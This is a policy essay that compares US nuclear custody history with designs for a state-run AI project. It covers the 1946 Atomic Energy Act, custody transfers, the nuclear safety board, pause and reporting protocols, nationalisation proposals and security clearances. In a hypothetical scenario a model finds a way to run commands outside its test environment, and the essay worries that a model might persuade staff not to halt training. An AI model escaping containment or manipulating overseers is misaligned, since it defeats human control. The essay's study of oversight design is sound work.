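The Army Corps of Engineers ran the American bomb project from 1942 under the name Manhattan Engineer District. The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, chose the sites, the contractors and the security rules, and tried to limit each scientist to the information his own job required. Groves answered to the civilian secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and a small committee under the scientist Vannevar Bush reviewed his work. Very few members of Congress knew what they were funding. Harry Truman had investigated war spending as a senator, but he learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

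Groves had the equivalent of all seven powers that a military can hold over a data centre, but civilians did most of the scientific and industrial work. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state. The Army planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform but gave up the idea after leading physicists objected.

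*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), dates the first formal handover to 13 July 1945, when Groves's deputy signed a receipt for the Los Alamos plutonium. The Army used up the plutonium three days later in the first nuclear test.

### The fight over the peacetime law

In May 1945, before the war ended, Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise the president on the bomb. Its members soon began drafting a law that would let the military keep shaping atomic research after the war with little oversight from other agencies, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. That autumn, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that called for a part-time governing board and a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving military officers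 could fill any of these posts.

Critics called this military control, which was partly unfair. The bill allowed officers to serve but did not require it, and it also provided for civilian control, according to an encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The part-time board was a better reason to worry, because members who met only occasionally would have struggled to supervise a full-time administrator. A general in that job might have run the programme much as Groves had.

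Byron Miller, who had helped draft the rival bill, said in 1948 that many scientists were tired of arbitrary decisions and of officers who showed little interest in understanding their work. Other critics, he said, feared that armed forces built on obedience would not respond to the public. The Army's supporters could reply that Groves had delivered a working bomb in three years.

Senator Brien McMahon's bill won, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could hold no other job, which in effect excluded serving officers. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant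 that could make enough of it for a bomb. The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year. He could also order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and later transfers of custody depended on this power.

The armed forces kept a role in the system. An officer had to head the Commission's military division, and a Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy departments. The Commission had to consult this committee and keep it fully informed on anything the committee considered military. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to either department's secretary, who could take the matter to the president for a final ruling. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed the committee, did not want it to meet "a single closed door".

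The Commission and the services were supposed to keep each other informed, but in late 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, complained that the services had planned a training exercise with nuclear weapons without telling him.

The Act also required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who would see secret atomic data. These investigations were an early form of today's reliability checks. In 1954 the Commission revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

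### How the armed forces got the weapons

In 1948 the liaison committee defined custody as accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing weapons, and making them available for military training and scientific study. The definition did not include permission to use them.

When Lilienthal briefed Truman in April 1947, the country had about 13 bombs, all unassembled and in the Commission's custody. The armed forces wanted custody of them. In May 1948, General Kenneth Nichols argued on their behalf that one chain of command should control both the weapon and its crew, and that crews had to handle and repair a bomb before they could rely on it. The Commission replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, that scientists learned how to improve them by inspecting them, and that a rehearsed emergency transfer would be fast enough. Truman sided with the Commission in July,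 a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. He cited both public policy and technical reasons.

By 1950 nobody could seriously claim that soldiers were unable to look after the weapons. The Commission had too few people to do this itself, so from June 1949 military staff inspected and maintained the weapons under its supervision. At one storage site, Baker, the Commission had eleven people and the armed forces had about 500.

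Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so a president could transfer custody in stages by sending the rest of the bomb to an air base and leaving the core with the Commission.

| Date | What the president transferred | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Bombs without cores, for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | The Korean War began, and the first strikes would take less time to prepare |
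| 1951 | A small number of cores, for Guam | The services wanted complete weapons near the bombers |
| June 1953 | Cores for bombs already on ships and at bases where no foreign government had to agree | Flying cores out in a crisis could cause delays |
| August 1955 | More weapons, except those above 600 kilotons, which the Commission kept even on military bases and ships | The services wanted more weapons close to the forces that would use them |
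| February 1959 | All weapons at operational bases, whatever their power | Divided custody slowed loading and resupply |
| February 1967 | The last reserve, about 6 per cent of the stockpile | The Commission saw no practical purpose in keeping it |

The Commission's custody of the largest weapons became a formality within two years. It first sent civilian custodians to ships and bomber bases. This proved impractical at sea, so it appointed the ships' captains, and later the base commanders, as custodians, even though the rule was meant to restrict those officers' access to the weapons.

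Emergency transfers also became easier. Under a 1956 procedure, a single senior commander could declare a defence emergency, which would transfer every finished weapon to the armed forces without fresh approval from the president. A revised procedure in 1960 allowed only the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority to give the order, and required a code word to prove it was genuine.

The Commission also could not count on being consulted. When its chairman, Gordon Dean, somehow learned in 1951 that the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear cores, he telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the request.

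The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense concludes that the dispute ended in "amicable harmony". This is the winning side's account, and censors have removed many of its numbers. The office attributes the change mainly to the need for speed, because missiles and alert bombers had cut decision time from hours to minutes. That is convincing for weapons on missiles and aircraft but much less so for the 1967 reserve, which was in storage. The Commission itself proposed giving up the reserve, and expected to save 36 posts and $293,000 a year.

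President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that the armed forces still needed the president's authority, direct or delegated, to use the weapons they held. President Eisenhower delegated some of this authority by authorising in advance the use of nuclear weapons for the air defence of the United States. Engineers later gave presidents a physical means of control, the coded lock. In 1965 President Johnson's government ordered these locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in continental Europe, including those for American units.

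### Government laboratories with private operators

The laboratories and factories remained under civilian control. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) records that Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and three years later brought most federal energy programmes together in the Department of Energy. The department owns the weapons laboratories, and companies and universities run them under contract. Such sites are usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated".

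The Army had chosen this arrangement during the war because it had few nuclear scientists of its own, DuPont knew how to build and run a huge chemical plant, and a university could recruit physicists who did not want to join the Army. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to run its plants itself or keep the wartime contracts. Keeping them was easier because the staff were already in place and their employers could pay them outside the civil service scales.

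In return, the Act required contractors that made fissionable material to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. They therefore had much weaker rights than a tenant like Carlyle, which would finance and operate its own buildings at Fort Bliss.

This arrangement works only if the government has enough skilled people to supervise the contractor. Hanford, now a clean-up site, has about 13,000 workers, most of them contractors and subcontractors. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports that the Energy Department's staff there fell from 305 to 209 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Replacing them will be slow, because some project directors need up to ten years to qualify fully. The nuclear weapons agency has also shrunk, from 1,991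 federal staff to 1,755 in a little over a year (Defense Daily, *GAO*, 2026).

### A safety board that can only recommend

The Energy Department both operates the weapons plants and regulates their safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an independent check. The president appoints its five civilian members with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them.

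The Board has strong powers to find things out. Under the statute, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) has published with its amendments, it may:

- examine the design, construction, operation and closure of the department's defence nuclear facilities;
- investigate any event or practice that may endanger public health and safety;
- summon witnesses and documents, with a court to enforce the summons;
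- station its own inspectors at a site; and
- require reports from the energy secretary, including classified information.

The version of the law on govinfo also gives the Board "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the secretary has assigned to a facility. The Board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it may see information about them when its work requires it.

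The Board cannot give the department orders, and its reviews must not delay construction. According to PolicyRisk's *Board recommendations*, the Board must send the secretary a draft recommendation at least 30 days before the final one, then publish the final version with any letters from the secretary. The secretary can reject the advice but must publicly explain why.

A recent case from Nevada shows how little this can achieve. Scientists there experiment with plutonium and explosives about 1,000 feet underground, in tunnels crossed by geological faults. In 2024 the Board warned that nobody had established whether the faults were active, and that an earthquake might topple equipment onto an experiment and set it off. That December the department replied that it was planning an investigation. In 2026 the Board said that no substantive action had followed, according to Nuclear Power Daily's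 *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026). The faults may be harmless, but for now the Board can only keep asking the department to investigate them.

A president can also weaken the Board by leaving its seats empty. It needs three members for a quorum, and if it has fewer, the chair can carry out the Board's main functions for no more than a year.

### How far the analogy holds

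Frontier AI resembles early nuclear work in several ways. Developers keep their methods secret, and governments fear that rivals will steal them. Large training runs need a few enormous sites, as plutonium production did. Competition between states also puts pressure on civilian control. Truman kept nuclear weapons in civilian custody during the Berlin crisis of 1948, but he began transferring them to the military after the first Soviet nuclear test and the outbreak of war in Korea.

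In 1946 the government already owned almost everything it gave to the Commission, so the Act mainly moved property from one agency to another. Today's AI data centres, by contrast, belong to companies, some of which also have large stakes in the developers that use their machines. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how Amazon, for example, had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024 while also selling it computing. An AI commission with the powers of 1946 would first have to buy or seize the data centres it was supposed to own.

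Data centres' civilian customers are another complication, because nuclear weapons stores have none. Private utilities can run nuclear power stations under licence because the stations are separate from the weapons plants, but the same chips in a data centre might serve a bank and an army on the same day.

The biggest difference between nuclear cores and model weights is that weights can be copied. When the Atomic Energy Commission gave the Air Force a core, the Commission no longer had it, and inspectors could later count the cores to check that none was missing. A company could give an army a copy of a model and still keep the original, and inspectors could not later prove by counting that the army had returned every copy.

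Grogan sees copying as an advantage for governments, because a state that holds the weights can use a model regardless of its supplier's policies. That advantage lasts only until the state needs a newer model.

### What carries over to AI

The Commission's laboratories and factories are the closest nuclear equivalent of a training campus, and they stayed under civilian ownership throughout the Cold War. The armed forces took over finished weapons because they needed them next to aircraft and missiles. An army that needs a model at short notice can make the same argument for having its own copy and the chips to run it, but not for commanding the campus where a company trains the model.

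Any law that creates a civilian custodian should state who can transfer the models and on what conditions. The 1946 Act left this to the president, so the armed forces could obtain nearly the whole stockpile without Congress voting on any transfer. The case for requiring a vote is stronger for model weights, because the government may never be able to reverse the transfer. Encryption might be a partial substitute for the removable core, with the army storing the encrypted weights and a civilian body keeping the key. But once the army had the key, it could decrypt the weights and make an unprotected copy, unless the hardware prevented this.

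The distinction between holding a weapon and being allowed to use it is harder to apply to an AI model. A president can reserve the decision to fire a nuclear weapon because that decision would be extremely rare, but could not approve each of the millions of requests that an army might send to a model. The president could approve types of use, such as cyber attacks, but somebody would then have to check that each request fell within an approved type.

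Legal custody also gives a civilian agency little control if it has too few staff. Suppose Congress made a civilian commission the custodian of every model trained at Camp Harrow, but gave it only eleven people, as the Atomic Energy Commission had at Baker. Soldiers and the operator's engineers would store, test and run the models. The commission would know mostly what they chose to report, which would be too little to refuse a transfer on technical grounds.

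The Safety Board's rights of access, including the right to station resident inspectors and to see classified information, would suit AI well. But its procedure would be too slow, because a training run may last only weeks and the Board must wait 30 days between a draft recommendation and the final one. Inspectors at an AI site would need the power to suspend a run while a recommendation was being considered.

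## What designs have been proposed for a state-run AI project?

A state-run AI project would bring a country's most powerful AI work into one programme under government direction. The United States has no such project, only proposed designs. These usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Most leave the final decision to the president or to officials who answer to him. They differ more in who could refuse him. Depending on the design, Congress could withhold money, allies could withdraw, or a board of experts could use its legal power to stop a training run.

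AI companies can currently refuse to give the military access to their models. According to SoylentNews, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, in early 2026 whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the defence department access to an AGI. She said no, and added, "We control which models we deploy." A state-run project would remove the companies' power to refuse, so its designers have to decide whether someone else should have it.

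### A Manhattan Project under the president

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal in November 2024. It urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The commission did not say who would lead the project or who could stop a training run, so the main check would be Congress's control of the budget.

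The commission proposed something closer to a very large defence purchase, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project, where General Groves gave the orders in the 1940s, suggests a chain of command. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it, whereas companies began the work on today's AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

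Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described such a project more fully in June 2024. "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, is both a forecast and a proposal. He expected Washington to be debating a government AGI programme by 2026 or 2027 and to have one in some form soon afterwards. The leading AI companies would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred of their researchers would move to a secure site. The companies would keep their owners, but their relationship with the state would resemble the one Boeing or Lockheed Martin has with the defence department.

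The chain of command in Aschenbrenner's project would run through the national security agencies to the president. Aschenbrenner considers this safer than leaving superhuman AI to a company's chief executive, because the state has courts, a legislature and officers who swear to uphold the Constitution. These are real checks, but most work slowly and need information, which Groves kept from nearly all of Congress during the Manhattan Project. The checks would also be weakest against a president who used the project for his own ends, since everyone in it would report to him.

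In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) built a "US National Project" scenario from accounts by Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They rated it against light regulation of private companies, roughly the present arrangement.

| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or other malicious actors misuse AI | Low | High |
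| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar harm | High | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project would make war and authoritarian rule more likely but would reduce misuse, mainly because fewer people could get hold of powerful models. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development and expects a halt to be necessary.

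In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likens this to Roosevelt's decision to give the atomic bomb project to the army, and notes that Trump's move leaves Congress out, at least for now. The comparison is premature, because no public announcement appears to have given Clayton a data centre or a model to train. But if the force grew into a state-run AI project, it would start with the chain of command that Aschenbrenner described, because Clayton is an intelligence chief who answers to the president.

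### A partnership that allies could leave

A project could also include other democracies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. As a pilot, the partners would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, possibly by arranging for chip makers to sell only to the partnership for a time.

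The US government would make the final decisions. It would inform and consult allies and companies, but would probably not give them a vote. American security agencies would guard the site, protect its networks and vet its staff. Companies would design the chips, run the cluster, train the models and share the profits. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get limited access to the technology. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

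The check on the president would be that partners could leave. The threat is serious because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most advanced chips. But Belfield doubts that all the allies could carry it out, since those in East Asia depend on the United States for their defence. The threat would also weaken over time. An ally could stop the project by withholding chips before the cluster was built, but if it left after the training run, the United States would keep the chips and the finished weights. And no government could negotiate its exit quickly enough to stop a dangerous run already under way.

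Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He ranks the national project first only for security and last for resistance to misuse, whereas Barnett and Scher rate the misuse risk of a national project as low. The two assessments are compatible because Barnett and Scher consider misuse by terrorists who obtain a model, while Belfield considers misuse by a government that uses its own model against its citizens.

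Belfield thinks outright nationalisation of AI companies is very unlikely. Buying them would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. The US government also has little recent experience of running large industries and would need the companies' engineers to take part willingly.

### A civilian agency with the army as one customer

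Congress could instead put a civilian agency in charge, as it did with atomic energy in 1946. The agency would own the computers, and companies or universities would run the sites under contract, as they run the nuclear weapons laboratories. The armed forces could order models from the agency but could not direct its training runs. If the agency refused an order, the armed forces would have to persuade the president to overrule it.

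This design is still less developed than the others. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, defends the general principle by arguing that publicly run programmes have long driven American innovation. In his notes on the paper, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood objects to its comparison of AI companies with public utilities. He points out that a water company's customers cannot switch to a foreign supplier, whereas AI companies face competitors abroad who may move faster.

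In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) suggest that the government take over the companies if investors lose confidence in them, when the price would be much lower. They want public ownership to align the models with democratic values instead of profit.

A state-run AI agency could end up working mainly for the military even if civilians own it. The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* argues, according to OODA Loop's summary, that the Atomic Energy Commission put nuclear weapons ahead of electricity and so delayed power that might have become almost free. The commission did give priority to weapons, but the promise of almost free power is hard to believe, because nuclear plants are expensive to build whoever owns them. An AI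 agency that earned most of its money from the army might likewise put military work first. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the agency directly and limiting the share of its computing that the army may use.

### A board that could stop the project

The most detailed plan for restraining a state-run project is Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She assumes that the US government has centralised AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features to make the project less dangerous.

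1. Information escalation. Technical staff must report warning signs, and have protected ways to do so.
2. Pause protocols. Staff and leaders can halt training, and the project must show that it is safe to continue.
3. Board oversight. A civilian-led board approves or forbids the riskiest steps.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, look for weaknesses in the safety work. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
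5. A geopolitics division. Analysts track rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threatened attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future treaty on AI, for example with controls built into chips.
7. A plan for automated research. The board limits how far AI systems may take over or speed up the project's own research.

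The president and the board would jointly head this structure. Many of the AI companies' employees might work for the project, so its reporting channels would have to be open to contractors as well as civil servants.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the geopolitics division kept strictly apart from the people building the models, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. But she also suggests the division could be an office in the defence department. If that department also ran the project, the same secretary would oversee both the development of the models and the estimates of rivals' progress.

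The project would limit how much AI systems could speed up research, even if its models could work faster, so that human reviewers could keep up. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing.

#### Reports and emergency messages

Technical staff would have to report on a model in three situations:

- at fixed intervals, such as every three months;
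- whenever the project's "effective compute" had grown by a set factor; and
- whenever a model showed any capability on an agreed list.

Effective compute is processing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so it rises if the same chips produce a better model. AI companies already use similar triggers for their own tests. In 2025 the trigger was a twofold increase at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 16-fold, reporting at every twofold increase would produce four reports, at every fourfold increase two, and at every sixfold increase one.

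The capability list matters because a model can improve suddenly without much more computing power. But the list works only for dangers that people have anticipated and can test for. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the companies' own lists too vague. She wants staff to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so leaders have time to act.

Routine reports could go through ordinary channels. For emergencies, she proposes a version of the Critical Information Communications system, or CRITIC, which carries urgent warnings from American agencies to the president and other top officials. In its first year, around 1960, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In State Department exercises, the target is now under ten minutes. Under rules from 1979, any official could write a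 CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send it on, to all recipients at once. In an AI project, the recipients would be the president, the board, the auditors and the risk monitoring team.

#### The dissent channel

Some warnings are matters of judgement. For example, an engineer may think a safety test is poorly designed without having seen a model do anything dangerous. Several agencies have dissent channels for such disagreements, but some of these channels only ensure that leaders hear the complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that requires the complaint to be resolved.

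Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants. There, a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection, ideally made up of experts in the subject from outside the employee's chain of command. In an AI project, the internal auditors could serve on the panel. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal the result.

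Anonymity is important because fear of retaliation has discouraged people from using existing dissent channels. Agencies have occasionally punished dissenters, though most prohibit it. A surrogate would help less in a small team, where a manager could probably guess who had complained. Legal protection for whistleblowers would matter more there, but it is unclear whether current laws cover dissent channels.

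#### Who can order a pause

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by instructing a designated point of contact, who could act alone. Senior staff would take turns as the point of contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it persuaded them not to stop the run. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line.

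A saboteur could abuse the power to pause training, so Hastings-Woodhouse requires approval from increasingly senior people as the pause gets longer, starting after about an hour. An hour is roughly 0.05 per cent of a 90-day training run, so an occasional false alarm would do little harm beyond the trouble of restarting. She also considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and reviewers would decide quickly. But nobody knows how fast a model could cause serious harm, so even a quick review might take too long.

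The project would also pause at planned checkpoints: before and after the main training, before staff began to use the model, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would give the board a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved, so the burden of proof would be on the people who wanted to go ahead.

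Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. Her rules would therefore probably cause long pauses, and she thinks the project should be ready for them. A president who believed that China was about to overtake the United States would be under great pressure to ignore the rules during such a pause.

#### What the board could decide

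Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would give a board legal authority over two main decisions: whether to train a large model with more computing power than before, and whether to use a new model for particular kinds of research. Board members would be technical experts under civilian leadership, with the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. She takes much of this from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations, but her board could forbid these activities, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can with reactors.

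The board would use simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as changing a reporting rule, and supermajorities for more serious ones, such as restarting training after a pause. If the board had five members and needed four votes to restart, any two members could keep training paused.

Such a board would be very powerful, so Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to questions of technical safety. Elected leaders and their advisers would decide how to use the models and whether to negotiate with other countries. She admits that the boundary between these roles is blurred, because fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts. Huntington's border between policy and operations has a similar weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse also excludes the concentration of power in a government project from the scope of her work. The board could therefore stop an unsafe training run, but would have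 no clear right to stop a safe model from being used to spy on the president's opponents.

### A warning at two in the morning

Suppose that a state project has taken over Camp Harrow and is training one model across all ten halls. At 2 a.m. a technician notices that the model has found a way to run commands outside its test environment. That capability is on the project's list. Under the rules Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, events might go like this:

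1. The technician tells the point of contact to stop the run, and he does. She needs nobody else's permission.
2. She writes an emergency report. The NSA sends it to the president, the board, the auditors and the risk monitoring team, perhaps by 2.15.
3. By 3 a.m. she gives the auditors and the risk monitoring team a written justification for the pause.
4. They find the threat credible. Within a few more hours they bring in the board and a senior official whom the president has chosen for the purpose.
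5. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training can resume, the technical team must present a safety case and win a supermajority.

The president could also order a halt. For security, the site would have no outside network connection, so he could not switch the machines off remotely and would have to give the order to the same point of contact. If that person were ill or unreachable, neither the technician nor the president would have an authorised way to stop the run, so the project would need at least two points of contact on duty.

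The chain has more weak points if a military unit runs the site. The technician might be a sergeant, who would normally take a problem to her own officer first. If he told her to wait until morning, she would have to bypass him to report it sooner. The point of contact might be a captain whose colonel orders him to let the run continue. If the right to pause were only a project rule, the colonel could probably override it. If Congress had put it into law, the colonel's order would be unlawful and the captain could refuse. But he would have to make that judgement within minutes, and could face a court martial if he got it wrong. A civilian engineer under similar pressure would risk her job but could resign.

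The emergency report could also be obstructed, because the NSA, which would carry it, is part of the defence department. The defence secretary would be in charge of both the unit that had the problem and the agency reporting it. A direct civilian line from the site to the board would remove this weakness with little effort.

By morning the board might have voted to keep the run paused, but soldiers would still control the machines. The board would need its own staff in the building, or records the unit could not alter, to know whether the soldiers had obeyed. If the president backed the colonel, the board could go to court with a statute that supported it, but even an urgent case might take days.

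The colonel may be acting in good faith. He may have heard that a rival country is weeks ahead and seen several false alarms that month. The design is valuable mainly because it gives the decision to people whose careers do not depend on finishing the run. A military operator would weaken that separation unless the point of contact and the technicians answered to someone outside the unit.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

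Shortly after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. He was not calling for a takeover, which he said did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. He also said that companies and governments should work closely together.

Most of the year's practical proposals would give the government shares in AI companies. Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026) reported the company's offer in July. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) says Sam Altman proposed that every leading AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to US sovereign funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of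 the Golden Share* describes President Trump as an ally of that idea.

The terms of a government's stake in an AI company may matter more than its size. An ordinary 5 per cent shareholder can be outvoted and has no right to stop a training run. But a "golden share" carries special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, and can give a government more influence than a much larger ordinary stake. The Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar veto over an AI company could let the government block the release of a model.

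The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take full ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich owners should not control it. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* adds that only the state is powerful enough to match them. When some readers took the column for a plan to bail out investors, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He acknowledged there that he had not known how much France paid for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

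The United States would probably have to pay too. Ackerman's chosen tool, the Defense Production Act, no longer allows the president to take property, and the Constitution requires compensation. His argument that voters can remove a president but not Altman does not depend on the price. But Ackerman also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalisation could complete that process unless Congress decided who would command the models afterwards.

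Adam Thierer, by contrast, argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) against both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns AI companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees four dangers in government control.

The first risk is to innovation. Officials would choose which companies and technical ideas to support, and new firms would find it harder to challenge established ones. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Supporters of a state project can reply that frontier training is already closed to most newcomers. Belfield expects that, if past trends continue, a single training run will cost tens of billions of dollars within a decade, an amount only governments and the largest companies could afford. This reply works for training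 the largest models, but much less well for the many smaller companies that adapt and use them.

Thierer's concern about favouritism has better historical support. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s, concluded that the airlines' influence was too entrenched to reform, and helped abolish the board. Politics would also raise costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*. A future administration might require union labour or American-made equipment, which would make a government data centre slower to build than a private one. AI companies already lobby the government and depend on its contracts, as defenders of state control could point out, but public ownership would give officials more favours to grant.

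Thierer also argues that government direction would weaken the United States against China, because private investment and competition are American strengths. The Manhattan Project succeeded under government direction, but it had one well-defined goal and a wartime budget. AI has many uses, and a project that produced an excellent military model might do little for the rest of the economy.

Thierer's last objection, about speech, is that people increasingly get information from AI models, so a government that controlled the models could influence what people read and learn. He quotes David Sacks, whom he calls President Trump's AI czar, warning against "Central Government AI" and a "corporate-government fusion we’re already sliding toward". A state project could avoid some of this danger if it built only military and research models and left public chatbots to private companies. But Belfield's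 plan to absorb the remaining private projects would remove much of that protection.

The best argument for a single project concerns safety, and Thierer does not rebut it in arguing for competition. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that one national project could set a single standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. China still could. Congress could also impose one standard on every American developer by law, without the government owning any of them, and give a civilian regulator the power to stop a training run. That would not resolve Ackerman's complaint about private ownership, and Thierer would probably object if the law required a licence for each large model.

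## How are the people who oversee such sites selected and cleared?

An inspector with the power to stop a training run at a classified data centre would need a security clearance before she could read its logs. In the United States, a government agency selects her, investigates her background and then decides whether to grant the clearance. At an ordinary commercial data centre, the company vets its own staff, with less information and no common standard. The government has offered to help AI companies vet staff, and there are two proposed designs for stricter vetting.

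### How a US clearance works

Suppose a civilian agency wants an engineer to inspect the secret hall at Camp Harrow. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes a process of up to six steps.

1. Sponsorship. The agency offers her the job on condition that she passes, and sponsors her for a clearance. She cannot start the process herself.
2. Questionnaire. She gives details of her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, traditionally on Standard Form 86 (SF-86). A false or missing answer can cost her the clearance. She may also have to give fingerprints.
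3. First screening. The agency checks her identity, citizenship and credit, and searches police and financial databases. It may then grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time.
4. Investigation. An investigator compares her answers with records and may interview her and people who know her.
5. Judgement. An official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides whether she is eligible. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a medical or psychological examination.
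6. Continuous vetting. Automated checks look for signs of terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious payments, crime, credit problems and changes in public records, along with anything the agency itself wants to follow. She must fill in a new questionnaire every five years and report worrying behaviour, her own or a colleague's.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the defence department, carries out more than 95 per cent of background investigations. A military agency would therefore probably investigate the engineer even if a civilian agency employed her.

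The adjudicator applies 13 guidelines from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, usually shortened to SEAD 4.

| Guideline | What would worry an adjudicator |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage or the violent overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or investments abroad that a foreign state could use as leverage |
| C. Foreign preference | Acts that put another country's interests ahead of American ones |
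| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal conduct, or secrets that invite blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, or unwillingness to follow rules |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use or misuse of medicines |
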